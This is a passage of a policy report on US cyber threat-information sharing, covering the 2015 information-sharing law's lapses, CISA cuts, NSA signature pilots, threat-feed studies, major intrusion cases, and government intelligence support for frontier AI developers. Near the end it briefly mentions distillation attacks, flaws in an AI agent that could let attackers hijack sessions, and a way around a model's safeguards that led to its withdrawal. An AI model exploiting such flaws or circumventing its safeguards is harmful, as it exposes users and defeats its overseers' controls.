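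| Period | Status of the Act |
|---|---|
| December 2015 to September 30, 2025 | In force under the original ten-year term |
| October 1 to November 12, 2025 | Lapsed |
| To January 30, 2026 | In force under a short extension |
| January 31 to February 3, 2026 | Lapsed |
| To September 30, 2026 | In force under a second extension |
| To December 11, 2026 | In force under a stopgap funding law |

DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* that the September stopgap moved the deadline before the Act could lapse a third time. The Act is therefore in force on December 5, 2026, six days before it expires.

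Federal funding runs out on the same day. At the end of November, Congress had not passed another stopgap, though one looked likely, and the White House had reportedly suggested funding the government through March 31 (Trapnell, 2026, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*). A new stopgap would extend the Act only if Congress wrote the extension into it, as it has done before.

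The House version of the annual defense bill would extend the Act for ten years, and 35 business groups have asked negotiators to keep that provision (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*). The Senate version leaves it out. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible for the Act, has blocked any long-term renewal that doesn't also limit officials' pressure on social media companies.

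Paul objects to the agency's past work on disinformation, not to the exchange of malicious domains. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that Senator Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, accuses Paul of conflating the agency with the law. Senior cyber officials in the Trump administration have also asked Congress for a straightforward extension. The long delay is therefore poor evidence that Congress doubts the value of sharing.

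### What changes when the Act lapses

Companies can still share during a lapse, but they lose the Act's protection for anything new they do. Their lawyers then have to ask whether some other law permits a particular disclosure, whether a customer could sue over it, and whether a journalist could obtain it through an open-records request. AIS can probably keep running, because DHS was already building it under other powers before the Act.

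Some of these risks are more serious than others. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said in 2014, before the Act existed, that properly designed sharing of threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Wiretap laws have exceptions, including one for consent, which many employers obtain when staff log in. The open-records and liability questions are harder to settle quickly, and an indicator may go stale in the meantime.

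Predictions of serious damage have not come true so far. The Congressional Research Service warned that without the Act's authorizations, the market for security services between companies might collapse. Michael Daniel, head of the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share threat intelligence, told Roll Call he hadn't seen "too much change". His account is more believable because he wants the Act renewed. But he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged organizations from starting to share or sharing more.

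The second effect would be hard to measure. Daniel's members already have agreements and lawyers, so they are among the least likely to stop sharing. The cargo-pump company has neither, and nobody would notice if it decided not to send a report. Two lapses totaling about six weeks also can't show what would happen if the Act ended permanently.

Renewing the Act unchanged would also leave some uncertainty, because it does not specifically mention AI. The Government Accountability Office reported in November 2026 that experts saw unclear liability as a key reason companies hesitate to share information about AI tools, according to Bureaucracy Times. Daniel thinks the Act's definitions could already cover much of what companies need, but would like Congress to add terms for threats such as distillation attacks, in which someone copies a model's abilities by training another model on its answers.

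### Fewer people at CISA

Legal protection for a report is less useful if CISA has too few people to analyze it. The agency had roughly 3,400 employees at the start of 2025 and lost about a third of them during the year. The White House has since sought deeper cuts to its budget than Congress has.

Daniel told Roll Call that CISA had issued fewer alerts in the year after the Act first expired. He attributed this to reduced staffing and funding, not the lapse. He gave the same reason for NIST now adding context to only some of the software flaws in its public database. These losses may matter more to small companies than the six weeks without legal protection, because small companies depend on others to tell them which flaws and attackers deserve attention.

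The effect on CISA's own threat hunting is harder to judge from the number of alerts. A drop in alerts could mean that the agency hunted less and found less, or that it had fewer people to write up what it found.

CISA has begun to rebuild. Geller (2026) reported in *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies* that in September 2026 the agency was preparing to bring in about 250 people for its core teams and setting up a new structure for working with industry. The new staff would replace about a quarter of those it lost in 2025. New analysts also need time to learn the work and earn the trust of the companies they call.

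### The reporting rule that has not arrived

When sharing is voluntary, the government doesn't learn about attacks that victims choose not to report. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) is meant to change that. Once CISA's rule takes effect, covered companies will have to report a serious incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it happened, and a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it.

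CISA proposed the rule in April 2024 and missed the October 2025 deadline to finish it. A DHS shutdown contributed to later delays (SC Media, *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September*, 2026). The final rule went to the White House for review on October 1, 2026, and was still there in late November. For now, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA (Mascellino, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, 2026). Many commenters asked CISA to cover fewer companies, so a pump maker can't yet be sure whether the rule will apply to it.

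CIRCIA provides for occasional reports from companies to the government after something has gone wrong. It will not replace the 2015 Act, which supports continuous exchange in every direction, including before an attack succeeds. Sending a domain through AIS will not meet a company's CIRCIA duty. As with defense contractors' reports, the 72-hour reporting period does not begin if nobody notices the intrusion.

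### How Britain does some of the matching

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, offers British organizations a free service called Early Warning. An organization registers its internet addresses and domain names. The center compares these with information from public, commercial and restricted sources, and notifies the organization if it finds signs of an infection or an exposed weakness.

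If the cargo-pump company were British, the center would do the matching and contact the company only when something concerned it. The company would not need a TAXII server or someone to sort through thousands of indicators. An FBI call can deliver a similar warning, but the FBI must first work out whose address it has found and whom to call, which Early Warning already has on record.

The service depends on activity visible from outside, such as an infected computer contacting a known malicious server. The company would still need its own logs and hunters to find an intruder moving between its internal servers.

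## How much government intelligence has added to detection

There is little public evidence on whether government intelligence helps companies catch intruders, and the most direct test dates from 2011. That year the Department of Defense recruited about 20 contractors for the Defense Industrial Base Cyber Pilot, which later grew into Enhanced Cybersecurity Services. The NSA supplied signatures, patterns that identify known malicious code or traffic, and the companies or their internet providers scanned for them.

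### Two detections out of 52

About halfway through the pilot's planned 90 days, Deputy Defense Secretary William Lynn said it had already brought in hundreds of new signatures and stopped hundreds of attempted intrusions, according to Miles in *Sharing intelligence helps contractors strengthen cyber defenses*.

Carnegie Mellon University's independent review for the department was much less favorable. The department did not publish it, but the Washington Post reported the main findings in January 2012. Nextgov's *DHS takes key role in DOD cybersecurity program* (2012) repeats the Post's figure that only two of the 52 incidents the pilot detected (about 4%) came to light through NSA data. The review did conclude that internet providers could handle classified signatures safely, which was one of the things the pilot set out to show.

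Senator Carl Levin, who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Hearing to Receive Testimony on U.S. Strategic Command and U.S. Cyber Command* (2012), similarly said the review had found that the NSA provided few signatures the companies did not already have. In many cases, he said, the companies had also caught advanced threats using methods that do not rely on signatures and that the NSA probably did not know about.

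The 52 incidents are hard to reconcile with Lynn's hundreds of stopped intrusions. He may have been counting something else, such as blocked attempts. If an attacker sends the same malicious attachment to 300 employees, a mail filter blocks 300 attempts, but an investigator would probably record one incident.

The figure of two in 52 is weaker evidence than it looks. The sample is small, and if it were a random sample of attacks on such companies, the true share that depended on NSA data could plausibly lie anywhere between 0.5% and 13%. The count also gives a routine infection the same weight as the theft of a missile design, so it does not show how serious the two NSA detections were. It also excludes any intrusion that both the companies and the NSA missed.

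The choice of companies probably matters most. The participants were defense contractors able to take part in a classified trial, and their security teams were evidently good. The pump-parts firm has no such team, and signatures that a large contractor already knew might all have been new to it. But the firm could have bought many of those signatures from a security vendor, so even a big improvement in its defenses would not show that the government's secrets had caused it.

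### The NSA's reply

General Keith Alexander, who led both the NSA and US Cyber Command, told Levin's committee that the review came early in the pilot and that the government could do better. He argued that companies and the government each see attacks that the other does not. He thought the pilot had got companies and agencies talking, and that their communication had continued to improve.

A week earlier, at the House Armed Services Committee's *Budget Request for Information Technology and Cyber Operations Programs* (2012) hearing, Representative Mike Conaway had asked how the NSA could tell whether the companies already knew its secrets. Alexander said he could answer better in a classified session, but mentioned two methods. The agency could learn from a company's defenses whether the company had a given signature. It could also see after a breach which companies had lacked the signature,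 because the attacker had got in that way.

The second method is good in principle. If the NSA held a signature on Monday and an intruder used the matching code against a contractor on Thursday, sharing the signature could well have prevented the intrusion. A list of such cases would be the most convincing evidence for the program, but Alexander gave no numbers in public.

Alexander did give the Senate committee one case, in which the NSA watched from foreign networks as an adversary tried to take about 3 gigabytes of data from a defense contractor. The agency then had to find people to contact at the company and persuade them to stop the theft. Alexander compared this to warning someone of a network attack by regular mail. According to Defense Daily, he told the House panel more generally that industry "doesn't always see when somebody is trying to attack or exploit them."

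The 3-gigabyte case and the Carnegie Mellon figure are compatible because they involve different kinds of help. A signature describes an attack that someone has already analyzed, and a well-run company may have analyzed it too. The NSA's observation was about one company on one day, and no vendor was selling that information.

### What happened to the signatures afterwards

The government expanded the scheme anyway. In January 2012 DHS took over communication with the internet providers. In May the Department of Defense opened its wider sharing program to all eligible contractors and made the signature service an optional part of it (*DoD Announces Expansion of Defense Industrial Base Voluntary Cybersecurity Information Sharing Activities*, 2012).

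Nextgov's *Pentagon cyber-threat sharing program lost participants* (2012) reported that five of the 17 initial companies withdrew during the pilot and one internet provider withdrew at the end. A department spokesman said the five had moved their resources to other priorities. Nextgov's *New mandate would require military contractors to report cyber breaches* (2012) reported that the five companies had apparently decided that taking part took too much time and money for the security it added.

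Four of the five, however, were considering a version in which they would receive signatures directly from the government, without paying a provider to apply them, so they may have objected more to the middleman than to the signatures. Two years later, a defense official conceded that the department had learned how good its contractors already were at locating attackers (reported in Nextgov's *Increased trust boosts Pentagon-industry info sharing* (2014)).

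By then DHS was running the service for other industries as Enhanced Cybersecurity Services. The DHS Office of Inspector General's *Implementation Status of the Enhanced Cybersecurity Services Program* (2014) found that the program had grown slowly. In March 2014, it reached companies in only three of 16 critical infrastructure sectors, through two internet providers. By May, 40 organizations were taking part. Vetting a new provider could take eight months, partly because the information could be classified as high as Top Secret.

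The providers received 50 to 60 indicators three times a week. One of the two providers then operating told the auditors that some indicators were redundant, that the format varied, and that most were unclassified and available elsewhere. DHS could not easily have refuted this, because the staff who reviewed the indicators had no way to check whether they were accurate or whether anyone else already had them. The staff also did the review by hand.

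The 2011 complaint came up again in 2014, about a different set of indicators and from a company with no obvious reason to criticize the service. This makes the Carnegie Mellon result harder to dismiss as an early problem.

### Audits that count indicators

Auditors have looked more often at AIS, CISA's free indicator feed. The number of participants rose during 2019 and 2020, but the DHS Office of Inspector General (2022) found that CISA had made limited progress in improving the quality of the information they received. The office described that information as "not always adequate to identify and mitigate cyber threats" (quoted in Inside Cybersecurity, *DHS Inspector General cites unresolved problems in info-sharing system*).

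A later audit by the same office found that participants fell from 304 in 2020 to 135 in 2022 and that the sharing of indicators fell by 93%, The Record reported. The auditors partly blamed CISA for having no strategy to recruit and keep organizations that contribute data. CISA attributed part of the decline to one federal partner that had stopped sharing, according to FedScoop's *CISA's outreach issues hinder threat-sharing service, watchdog says*.

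The total has since recovered, from about 1 million indicators in 2023 to more than 10 million in 2024. Most of that increase came from one private participant. Because one organization can sharply lower the total and another can sharply raise it, the total is very weak evidence of how many intruders anyone caught. It doesn't show that sharing failed in 2022 or succeeded in 2024.

The Department of Defense's Office of Inspector General has also audited the department's own information sharing. It examined whether defense agencies shared indicators promptly, removed irrelevant personal information and dealt with barriers to sharing. These criteria concern how the department handles information, so it could do well on all of them without sending contractors anything they could use.

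In 2015, Congress came closer to asking how much government intelligence adds to detection, at least on the government's own networks. A provision in the U.S. Code calls for an assessment of the costs and benefits of federal intrusion detection compared with commercial tools, "including the value of classified cyber threat indicators". The provision does not extend that assessment to contractors.

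### Why almost every feed looks unique

Much of the argument over the pilot was about whether the NSA's signatures were new to the companies. Studies of other feeds suggest that novelty is common but has little value by itself.

In 2019, Li, Dunn and colleagues, in *Reading the Tea Leaves*, compared 47 feeds of malicious IP addresses and 8 feeds of file hashes, some free and some paid for. They collected the data every hour, mostly between December 2017 and July 2018. One of their measures is a feed's exclusive contribution, the share of its indicators that appear in none of the other feeds. For a feed *A*:

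exclusive contribution = (indicators found only in *A*) ÷ (all indicators in *A*)

If a feed lists 1,000 addresses and 970 of them appear in no other feed, its exclusive contribution is 97%. Li and colleagues found that a few feeds overlapped a good deal but most did not, and that most indicators were unique to one feed. Feeds described as covering the same threat also differed greatly in size. Among lists of machines that scan the internet for weaknesses, one had 361,004 addresses and another had 1,572. The team got much the same results for two periods two years apart.

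Most of those feeds were free or fairly cheap, so more expensive intelligence might be better. Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues (2020), in *A different cup of TI?*, tested this with data from two leading vendors, in a market where a subscription costs roughly $100,000 to $650,000 a year. Vendors forbid customers to share the data, so one researcher analyzed it while interning at an organization that subscribed to both. The data covered six years and included 420,173 indicators.

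The two vendors' indicators barely overlapped with each other or with those in four large free feeds. Even for the 22 attacker groups that both vendors said they were tracking, the average overlap was between 2.5% and 4.0%, depending on the type of indicator. When both vendors listed the same indicator, the second listed it about a month after the first on average. The researchers chose generous assumptions, such as treating an indicator as valid for 360 days, so the real overlap is, if anything, lower.

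The implications depend on why the overlap is so low. Suppose a group uses 10,000 servers, domains and files, and each vendor finds 400 of them independently and at random. Each vendor has found 4% of the total, so about 4% of one vendor's list, or 16 indicators, should also appear on the other's. Ecologists use similar reasoning to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They mark and release one catch, then count the marked fish in the next. If the vendors' discoveries are independent and random, an overlap of 2.5% to 4.0% means that both vendors miss nearly everything the group uses.

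But vendors do not sample at random. One may have many customers among European banks and the other among Asian telephone companies, and an attacker may use different servers against each. Each vendor could then see most of what is aimed at its own customers, even though the two vendors' findings overlap very little. Vendors may also disagree about which group is behind an attack or include harmless addresses by mistake, and either would lower the overlap even if they had missed nothing. If vendors copied from each other, the overlap would rise and they would look more thorough than they are.

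Low overlap is therefore good evidence that no single feed comes close to covering everything. It does not show that a company would catch more intruders by adding a second feed, because the extra indicators would help only if they matched an attack on that company while the attacker was still using them.

The Defense Industrial Base program claims that 95% of its threat data is not commercially available. By the measure that Bouwman and colleagues used, either of the two vendors they studied could have made a similar claim about its own data compared with the other's, so the 95% figure is less distinctive than it may appear.

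*Sharing cyber threat intelligence* (Jin, Kim and colleagues, 2024) examined about 6 million STIX records from ten public sources. More than 90% were malware signatures or web addresses, and fewer than one indicator in a thousand came with a rule that a company could use to detect an attack. The sources shared most malicious web addresses promptly but were much slower with malware. Because it used public data, the study is not quite a replication of the earlier one, but it gives little reason to think that feeds have improved much since 2020.

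Customers seem less concerned about these problems than the researchers expected. Bouwman and colleagues interviewed 14 professionals who used paid intelligence, 11 in the Netherlands and three in Japan. Few worried about coverage, and price hardly mattered to them. They liked paid feeds because a smaller, better-chosen list took less of their analysts' time, and they used the reports to understand threats, guide business decisions and plan hunts as well as to detect attacks. The sample is too small to represent the whole market, but if analysts' time is the main constraint, a program that doubles its output of indicators may leave its members worse off.

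### How long intruders stay, and who tells the victim

Dwell time, the period between an intruder's entry and detection, is a closer measure of what defenders care about. The best-known figures are in the annual M-Trends reports from Mandiant, an incident response company owned by Google.

| Mandiant's cases | 2011 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Median dwell time | 416 days | 11 days |
| Victims who first learned from someone outside | 94% | 57% |

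Ransomware, rather than threat sharing, explains a good part of the fall in median dwell time from 416 days to 11. Ransomware gangs want victims to know about the intrusion and often announce themselves within days. In 2024, attackers told 14% of the victims in Mandiant's investigations, and the median dwell time in those cases was five days. Other outsiders, such as law enforcement agencies, security companies and business partners, told another 43%, so the share first told by government agencies must be below 43%.

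When one of these other outsiders gave the warning, the median dwell time was 26 days, compared with 10 when the company found the intruder itself. Companies tend to catch the easier intruders early, leaving outsiders to find the ones that the company's own defenses missed, so the longer dwell time does not mean that outsiders are slow.

Mandiant's sample also consists of organizations that knew they had a problem and could pay for expert help. It excludes a machine shop that never noticed its intruder and any intrusion that is still going on. The longest stays are the most likely to be missing, so the real median stay for skilled state groups must be longer than the one Mandiant can observe.

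Suspected Chinese spies have installed a backdoor called BRICKSTORM at American law firms, software providers and technology companies. Google reported in September 2025 that the intruders had stayed for an average of 393 days. That figure isn't strictly comparable with the 11-day median, because a few very long cases affect an average more than a median. The intruders put the backdoor on devices such as virtualization servers and network appliances, which usually cannot run the monitoring software that companies install on laptops. By the time anyone investigated, many victims had deleted the logs that would have shown how the intruders got in.

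BRICKSTORM also strongly supports the case against indicator feeds. Google had not seen the group use the same domain or the same copy of the malware against two victims, so a company could have loaded every indicator from every other victim and found nothing. Google instead advised companies to hunt for the group's methods, and it released a tool to search appliances for the general pattern of the malware. Outside intelligence still mattered a great deal, because someone had to discover the first victims and describe those methods.

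### Who found the intruders

Four well-documented state operations show who tends to detect an intrusion first. Russian intelligence ran the SolarWinds operation, and groups linked to China ran the other three.

| Operation | Who found it | What gave it away | Did government intelligence come first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds, 2020 | FireEye, a security company and a victim | An unfamiliar phone registered to an employee's account | No |
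| Storm-0558, 2023 | The State Department, as a Microsoft customer | Odd access to mailboxes, visible in its own logs | No |
| Volt Typhoon, 2023 | Microsoft and US agencies; the order is unclear | Suspicious behavior across several networks | Yes, for some victims |
| Salt Typhoon, 2024 | CISA on federal networks; at least one telephone company on its own | Traces on federal systems, then on rented servers | Yes, for some victims |

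In the SolarWinds case, the intruders hid a backdoor in updates to Orion, a widely used program for managing networks. Up to 18,000 customers installed the updates from March 2020 onward, and the intruders then exploited about 100 companies and nine federal agencies. FireEye, which owned Mandiant at the time, uncovered the operation late that year. Its security staff had noticed a second phone registered for logging in to an employee's account, and when they asked, the employee knew nothing about it.

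The government's shared detection system for civilian agencies had not caught the backdoor. GAO's *Information Security* (2016) had pointed out that the system compared traffic with known malicious patterns and did not look for departures from normal behavior, so it had no pattern to match a backdoor that was still unknown. The Justice Department noticed strange traffic from an Orion server in May 2020, as Wired reported in 2023, and called in outside experts, but they did not work out what it meant. Sharing this lead more widely, about six months before FireEye's discovery, might have helped, though unexplained traffic is harder to share automatically than a malicious address.

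The State Department discovered an intrusion by the group Storm-0558 in June 2023, apparently without the help of secret intelligence. In May, the group had begun using a stolen Microsoft signing key to forge the digital tokens that let people into their email. It read the mail of 22 organizations and took about 60,000 messages from the State Department alone. The department's security team caught the intrusion with an alert it had written for unusual access to mailboxes, and then told Microsoft. The alert relied on detailed logs that Microsoft sold as an extra at the time, so many other customers could not have run it. The case is easy to miscount as a government success because the department is part of the government, but any well-equipped customer might have found the intruder the same way.

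Volt Typhoon is a better case for government leads. The group got into American power, water, transport and communications networks, apparently so that it could disrupt them in a crisis. It used tools already on its victims' systems and left little malware to find. Microsoft said its analysts had come across the group while investigating an intrusion at a US port. American intelligence agencies were also following it, and they and Microsoft published warnings on the same day in May 2023. In early 2024, agencies said the group had been inside some victims' networks for at least five years.

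The government clearly found the intrusion first at one of those victims, a small public utility in Littleton, Massachusetts. In November 2023 the FBI told the utility that the group was probably in its network, where it had been for more than 300 days. Like the pump-parts firm, a utility of that size has few security staff and holds something that a foreign state wants. It would have had little chance of spotting an intruder who behaved like an administrator.

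Salt Typhoon broke into at least nine American telecommunications companies and collected call records and some conversations. Jen Easterly, then CISA's director, wrote in January 2025 that her agency's hunters had earlier found the same intruders on federal networks, before anyone understood the scale of the operation. That discovery helped investigators gain access to servers the group was renting, which led them toward the telephone companies. This is close to the ideal for sharing, in which detection on one network exposes the intruder on others. But T-Mobile said its own engineers had spotted unusual activity on its routers and cut off the connection it came from, which belonged to another provider.

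Four famous cases are not a fair sample, because operations become famous partly when someone is willing to explain how they were discovered. An agency that learned of an operation through a spy would keep quiet, so the record probably understates what governments knew. It is less likely to overstate what companies did, since a company that catches a state intruder by itself has good reason to say so.

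### A few good leads or a great many indicators

The evidence that bulk indicators help companies with strong defenses is weak. The 2011 review, the provider's complaint in 2014 and the audits of AIS all suggest that these companies gain little from another list, and the BRICKSTORM case suggests that they gain least against the groups they worry about most. Results from the NSA's web filter are fairly consistent with this. The agency's own indicators account for few of the blocked requests overall but nearly all of those at one group of military suppliers. Secret indicators may add almost nothing for most companies in most weeks, but a great deal for a few companies that a particular state has singled out.

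Bulk indicators still make sense for small suppliers if someone else applies them. Alexander told the senators that, according to a former head of the NSA's defensive arm, basic good practice alone would stop 80% of attacks. Small suppliers can easily add a free filter such as the NSA's, though it would not have found Volt Typhoon in Littleton.

Fewer examples support the case for specific leads, but they are much more persuasive. In Littleton and in the 3-gigabyte theft, the government knew something about a particular company that the company did not know, and no feed would have supplied it. The NSA also says that its intelligence on current attacks has disrupted state campaigns against contractors. It does not publish how many, although that count would be more informative than the number of indicators sent. For each warning, an agency could record whether the company found an intruder,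 how long the intruder had been there, and whether the company already knew. It could publish the totals without naming anyone or revealing a source.

These leads are rare, and they lose value quickly. The FBI's call to Littleton was still useful after 300 days because the intruder was still inside and had not yet cut anyone's power. If an intruder were stealing drawings, a company called after 300 days would mostly learn what it had lost. Alexander complained in 2012 that the NSA could see a theft under way but then had to work out how to reach the victim. The Defense Industrial Base program solves that problem for its members because DCISE already has their contact details. If the next victim is one of the tens of thousands of contractors that have not joined, officials may again have to find contact details before they can warn it.

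## The intelligence support AI developers have today

No public federal program exists specifically to warn frontier AI developers, the handful of companies that train the most capable models, that a foreign intelligence service is trying to steal their model weights. A developer has to use a program designed for others or rely on informal contacts. Officials would have little trouble reaching these companies, since several already talk to the NSA and the Commerce Department before they release a model, but those conversations are mostly about what the models can do.

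### Whether a developer can join the defense program

The Defense Industrial Base Cybersecurity Program is the obvious candidate for intelligence support to AI developers. Its rules don't mention them, so how the rules apply is open to interpretation until the Department of Defense decides.

A member has to be a defense contractor. The eCFR text defines the term broadly, so a single agreement to do research for the department or sell it something is enough. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI each won agreements worth up to $200 million, and Amazon and Microsoft have sold the department cloud services for years. Most of the leading US developers would probably meet the requirement, though Anthropic's status has since become doubtful.

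A member must also own or operate a covered contractor information system, which is harder to judge from outside. Suppose the Navy sends a developer maintenance manuals marked as CUI for adapting a model to help mechanics, and the developer stores them on its own unclassified servers. Those servers are a covered system, and the developer can apply. If the developer instead gives the Navy a copy of the model to run on a Navy network, it may never hold any covered information. Work on classified networks doesn't count either, because the definition includes only unclassified systems. One developer could therefore be eligible while another with an equally large contract is not.

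Membership might still do little to protect the weights, which a foreign state would probably want much more than the Navy's manuals. Members may generally use government furnished information (GFI) only on covered systems. If the developer keeps the manuals on a small separate network, it can search that network for a domain supplied by DCISE, the program's hub. On a plain reading, it can't search for it on the cluster (the large group of linked chips) where it trains its main model, because the cluster holds weights but no defense information.

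There are three possible ways around this. The simplest is for the government to authorize other uses in writing, which the rule allows. One letter from the department could be enough, but there is no public sign that it has written one.

The developer could also move the manuals onto the cluster, but that doesn't seem worth doing for a list of domains. The cluster would become a covered system, subject to the baseline security requirements and the 72-hour reporting duty, and two things that spies want would be in the same place.

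The third possibility is that some weights are themselves covered defense information. The definition includes information that a contractor develops in support of a defense agreement, if it falls into a CUI category. One category is controlled technical information, which can include software with a military application. A model the developer retrained on weapons data for the department might qualify. A general model built for commercial customers almost certainly would not, even if the department later bought access to it.

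The NSA's services for contractors are easier to qualify for, because a developer with an active defense contract can use them even if it holds no controlled unclassified information.

### A developer in dispute with the department

Anthropic signed its $200 million agreement with the Defense Department in July 2025. It wanted assurances that the department would not use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the department wanted to use them for all lawful purposes (Press Rundown, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026). The talks failed. On March 3, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a supply chain risk, and three days later the department ordered Claude removed within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply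 Label* (2026).

Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two separate laws. In August a federal judge in California ruled that the department had illegally punished the company for criticizing its views on AI. On September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, so the department can keep removing Claude and can bar contractors from using it for defense work (Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

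The case was about Claude as a product, not about whether officials may warn Anthropic of hackers, but it could easily affect those warnings. Whether Anthropic ever joined the Defense Industrial Base program is not public. If it did and then lost its last defense agreement, it would have to return or destroy its government-furnished information as the government directed. The department could also end Anthropic's participation while the company still had an agreement.

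The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (June 2026) adds another complication. It tells national security agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, one of which is that no vendor should be able to stop the government from using an AI system it depends on. Agency heads may grant exceptions of up to a year, and the memorandum gives threat intelligence sharing as one possible reason. The White House apparently recognized that a contract dispute could cut off intelligence sharing that both the government and the companies need.

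### What the government promised and what exists

The Biden administration made the clearest promise of intelligence support in its October 2024 National Security Memorandum on AI. Zafar's *Biden Admin Releases Sweeping Set Of Actions To Protect AI Misuse* reported that the memorandum extended earlier efforts to protect American technology by sharing more intelligence with the industry. According to the White House's fact sheet, the memorandum made foreign operations against the US AI sector a top-tier priority for intelligence collection and told agencies to give developers timely cybersecurity and counterintelligence information.

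This was close to what a developer would want, because an agency can't warn a developer about an operation nobody has been assigned to watch. But the memorandum gave officials 90 days to recommend changes to the government's intelligence priorities, and that period ended two days after President Trump took office. No public record shows how many warnings followed, if any. Trump rescinded the memorandum in June 2026.

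NSPM-11, which replaced it, is weaker on intelligence collection and more specific about help for companies. It tells the intelligence agencies to prioritize foreign AI technologies that threaten the United States, which is different from watching for foreign spies inside American AI companies, though a classified annex may cover that. The memorandum also tells the NSA's AI Security Center and several departments to form partnerships with willing companies within 120 days. The partnerships "may include" threat intelligence, joint exercises, help with vetting staff, better protection for data centers, and technical support like that given to defense contractors.

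The word "may" lets an agency set up a partnership on time without sharing any intelligence. The deadline passed in early October, and there is no public sign of what the agencies set up. The same push also directed the FBI and the intelligence director's office to build close relationships with frontier companies (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump memo pushes national-security agencies to move faster on AI*). That could lead to more calls like the one to the utility in Littleton, but such calls depend on whom the FBI happens to know.

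The AI Security Center has existed since 2023. Its public work consists largely of guidance, such as a paper on protecting the data used to train and run AI systems, described in HSToday's *NSA's AISC Releases Joint Guidance on the Risks and Best Practices*. In the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, which includes that year's intelligence act, Congress directed the center to write guidance on defending advanced AI from theft by foreign states, and the Department of Defense to draw up security requirements for the AI it buys. Good guidance might well prevent more thefts than a feed of indicators would, but it can't alert a developer to a break-in that has already happened.

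#### A sharing center still under discussion

The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI information sharing and analysis center (AI-ISAC). The Department of Homeland Security was to set it up with the White House cyber director's office and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models at the Commerce Department. In February 2026, Nick Andersen of CISA said that government and industry were still discussing the center and that he knew of no completion date (Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026)). There is no public sign that it has opened since.

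Some of the delay may reflect doubts about whether the industry needs a new body. IT-ISAC's *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* argues for using the centers that already exist. IT-ISAC is one of those centers, so it has an interest in the answer, but its argument is reasonable for ordinary attacks. Someone who breaks into a developer's systems with a stolen password is using a method that banks and software companies see every week. A specialist center would be more useful for attacks on systems that few other companies have, such as training clusters and the software that serves a model's weights.

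Developers can meanwhile use CISA's existing channels, including the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, whose playbook explains how AI companies and others can voluntarily report AI-related incidents and vulnerabilities (CISA, 2025). But CISA has lost staff and influence. It was missing from the AI security task force that Trump announced in October 2026, although the task force's job includes coordinating the government's dealings with AI companies (Geller, 2026, *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*).

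#### Information that mostly goes to the government

The busiest channels are for testing models. CAISI leads evaluations of early versions of models from Google, Microsoft and xAI, under agreements reported in giga.law's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*, and has worked with Anthropic and OpenAI since 2024. It shares some of what it learns with the developer. In 2025 it found two flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take over a user's session, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. This feedback was valuable, but it concerned flaws in a product rather than an intruder on OpenAI's network.

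The executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), dated June 2, 2026, gave the NSA a larger role. Developers can voluntarily give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. The NSA uses classified tests of hacking capabilities to decide which models qualify, and may share its assessments with the developer. Its deputy director said in August that the agency wanted access to all models but did not name the companies taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*).

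The order also created a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. In July the White House announced a group through which AI developers and operators of essential services would share flaws that AI systems had found, according to Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). A developer that learns of a flaw in its own cloud software this way can patch it to keep intruders from using it, but still won't learn whether one already has.

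AI developers' channel to the government can work well. In late 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The administration asked them to pause this work, partly because some intelligence officials feared that China could steal it (VandeHei, 2026, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*). Officials have not publicly cited a particular theft attempt, and the companies are still responsible for their own security.

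VandeHei also reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models after NSA scrutiny, more than the public knew. A developer that has just found an intruder might therefore hesitate to tell the agency that can hold up its next release, even if the agency only wants to help.

That concern has some precedent. On June 12, 2026, the government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, over a way around their safeguards that the company considered narrow. Anthropic restored access on June 30. Hersman (2026) argues in *Before the Next Mythos Moment* that the government and Anthropic had to improvise because they lacked shared facts, and that knowledge of how hostile actors seek dangerous AI capabilities remains highly classified. She thinks, though, that arrangements for sharing unclassified information are more developed for hacking than for biological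 threats.

The White House Accord of September 29, 2026, contains no known government promise to share intelligence with AI developers. Six companies voluntarily agreed to internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) also lists protections against unintended system access. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the bargain as "police yourselves". An outside auditor could find weaknesses, such as a developer keeping its logs for only 90 days, but has no more access to intercepted communications than the developer does.

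### What developers tell each other

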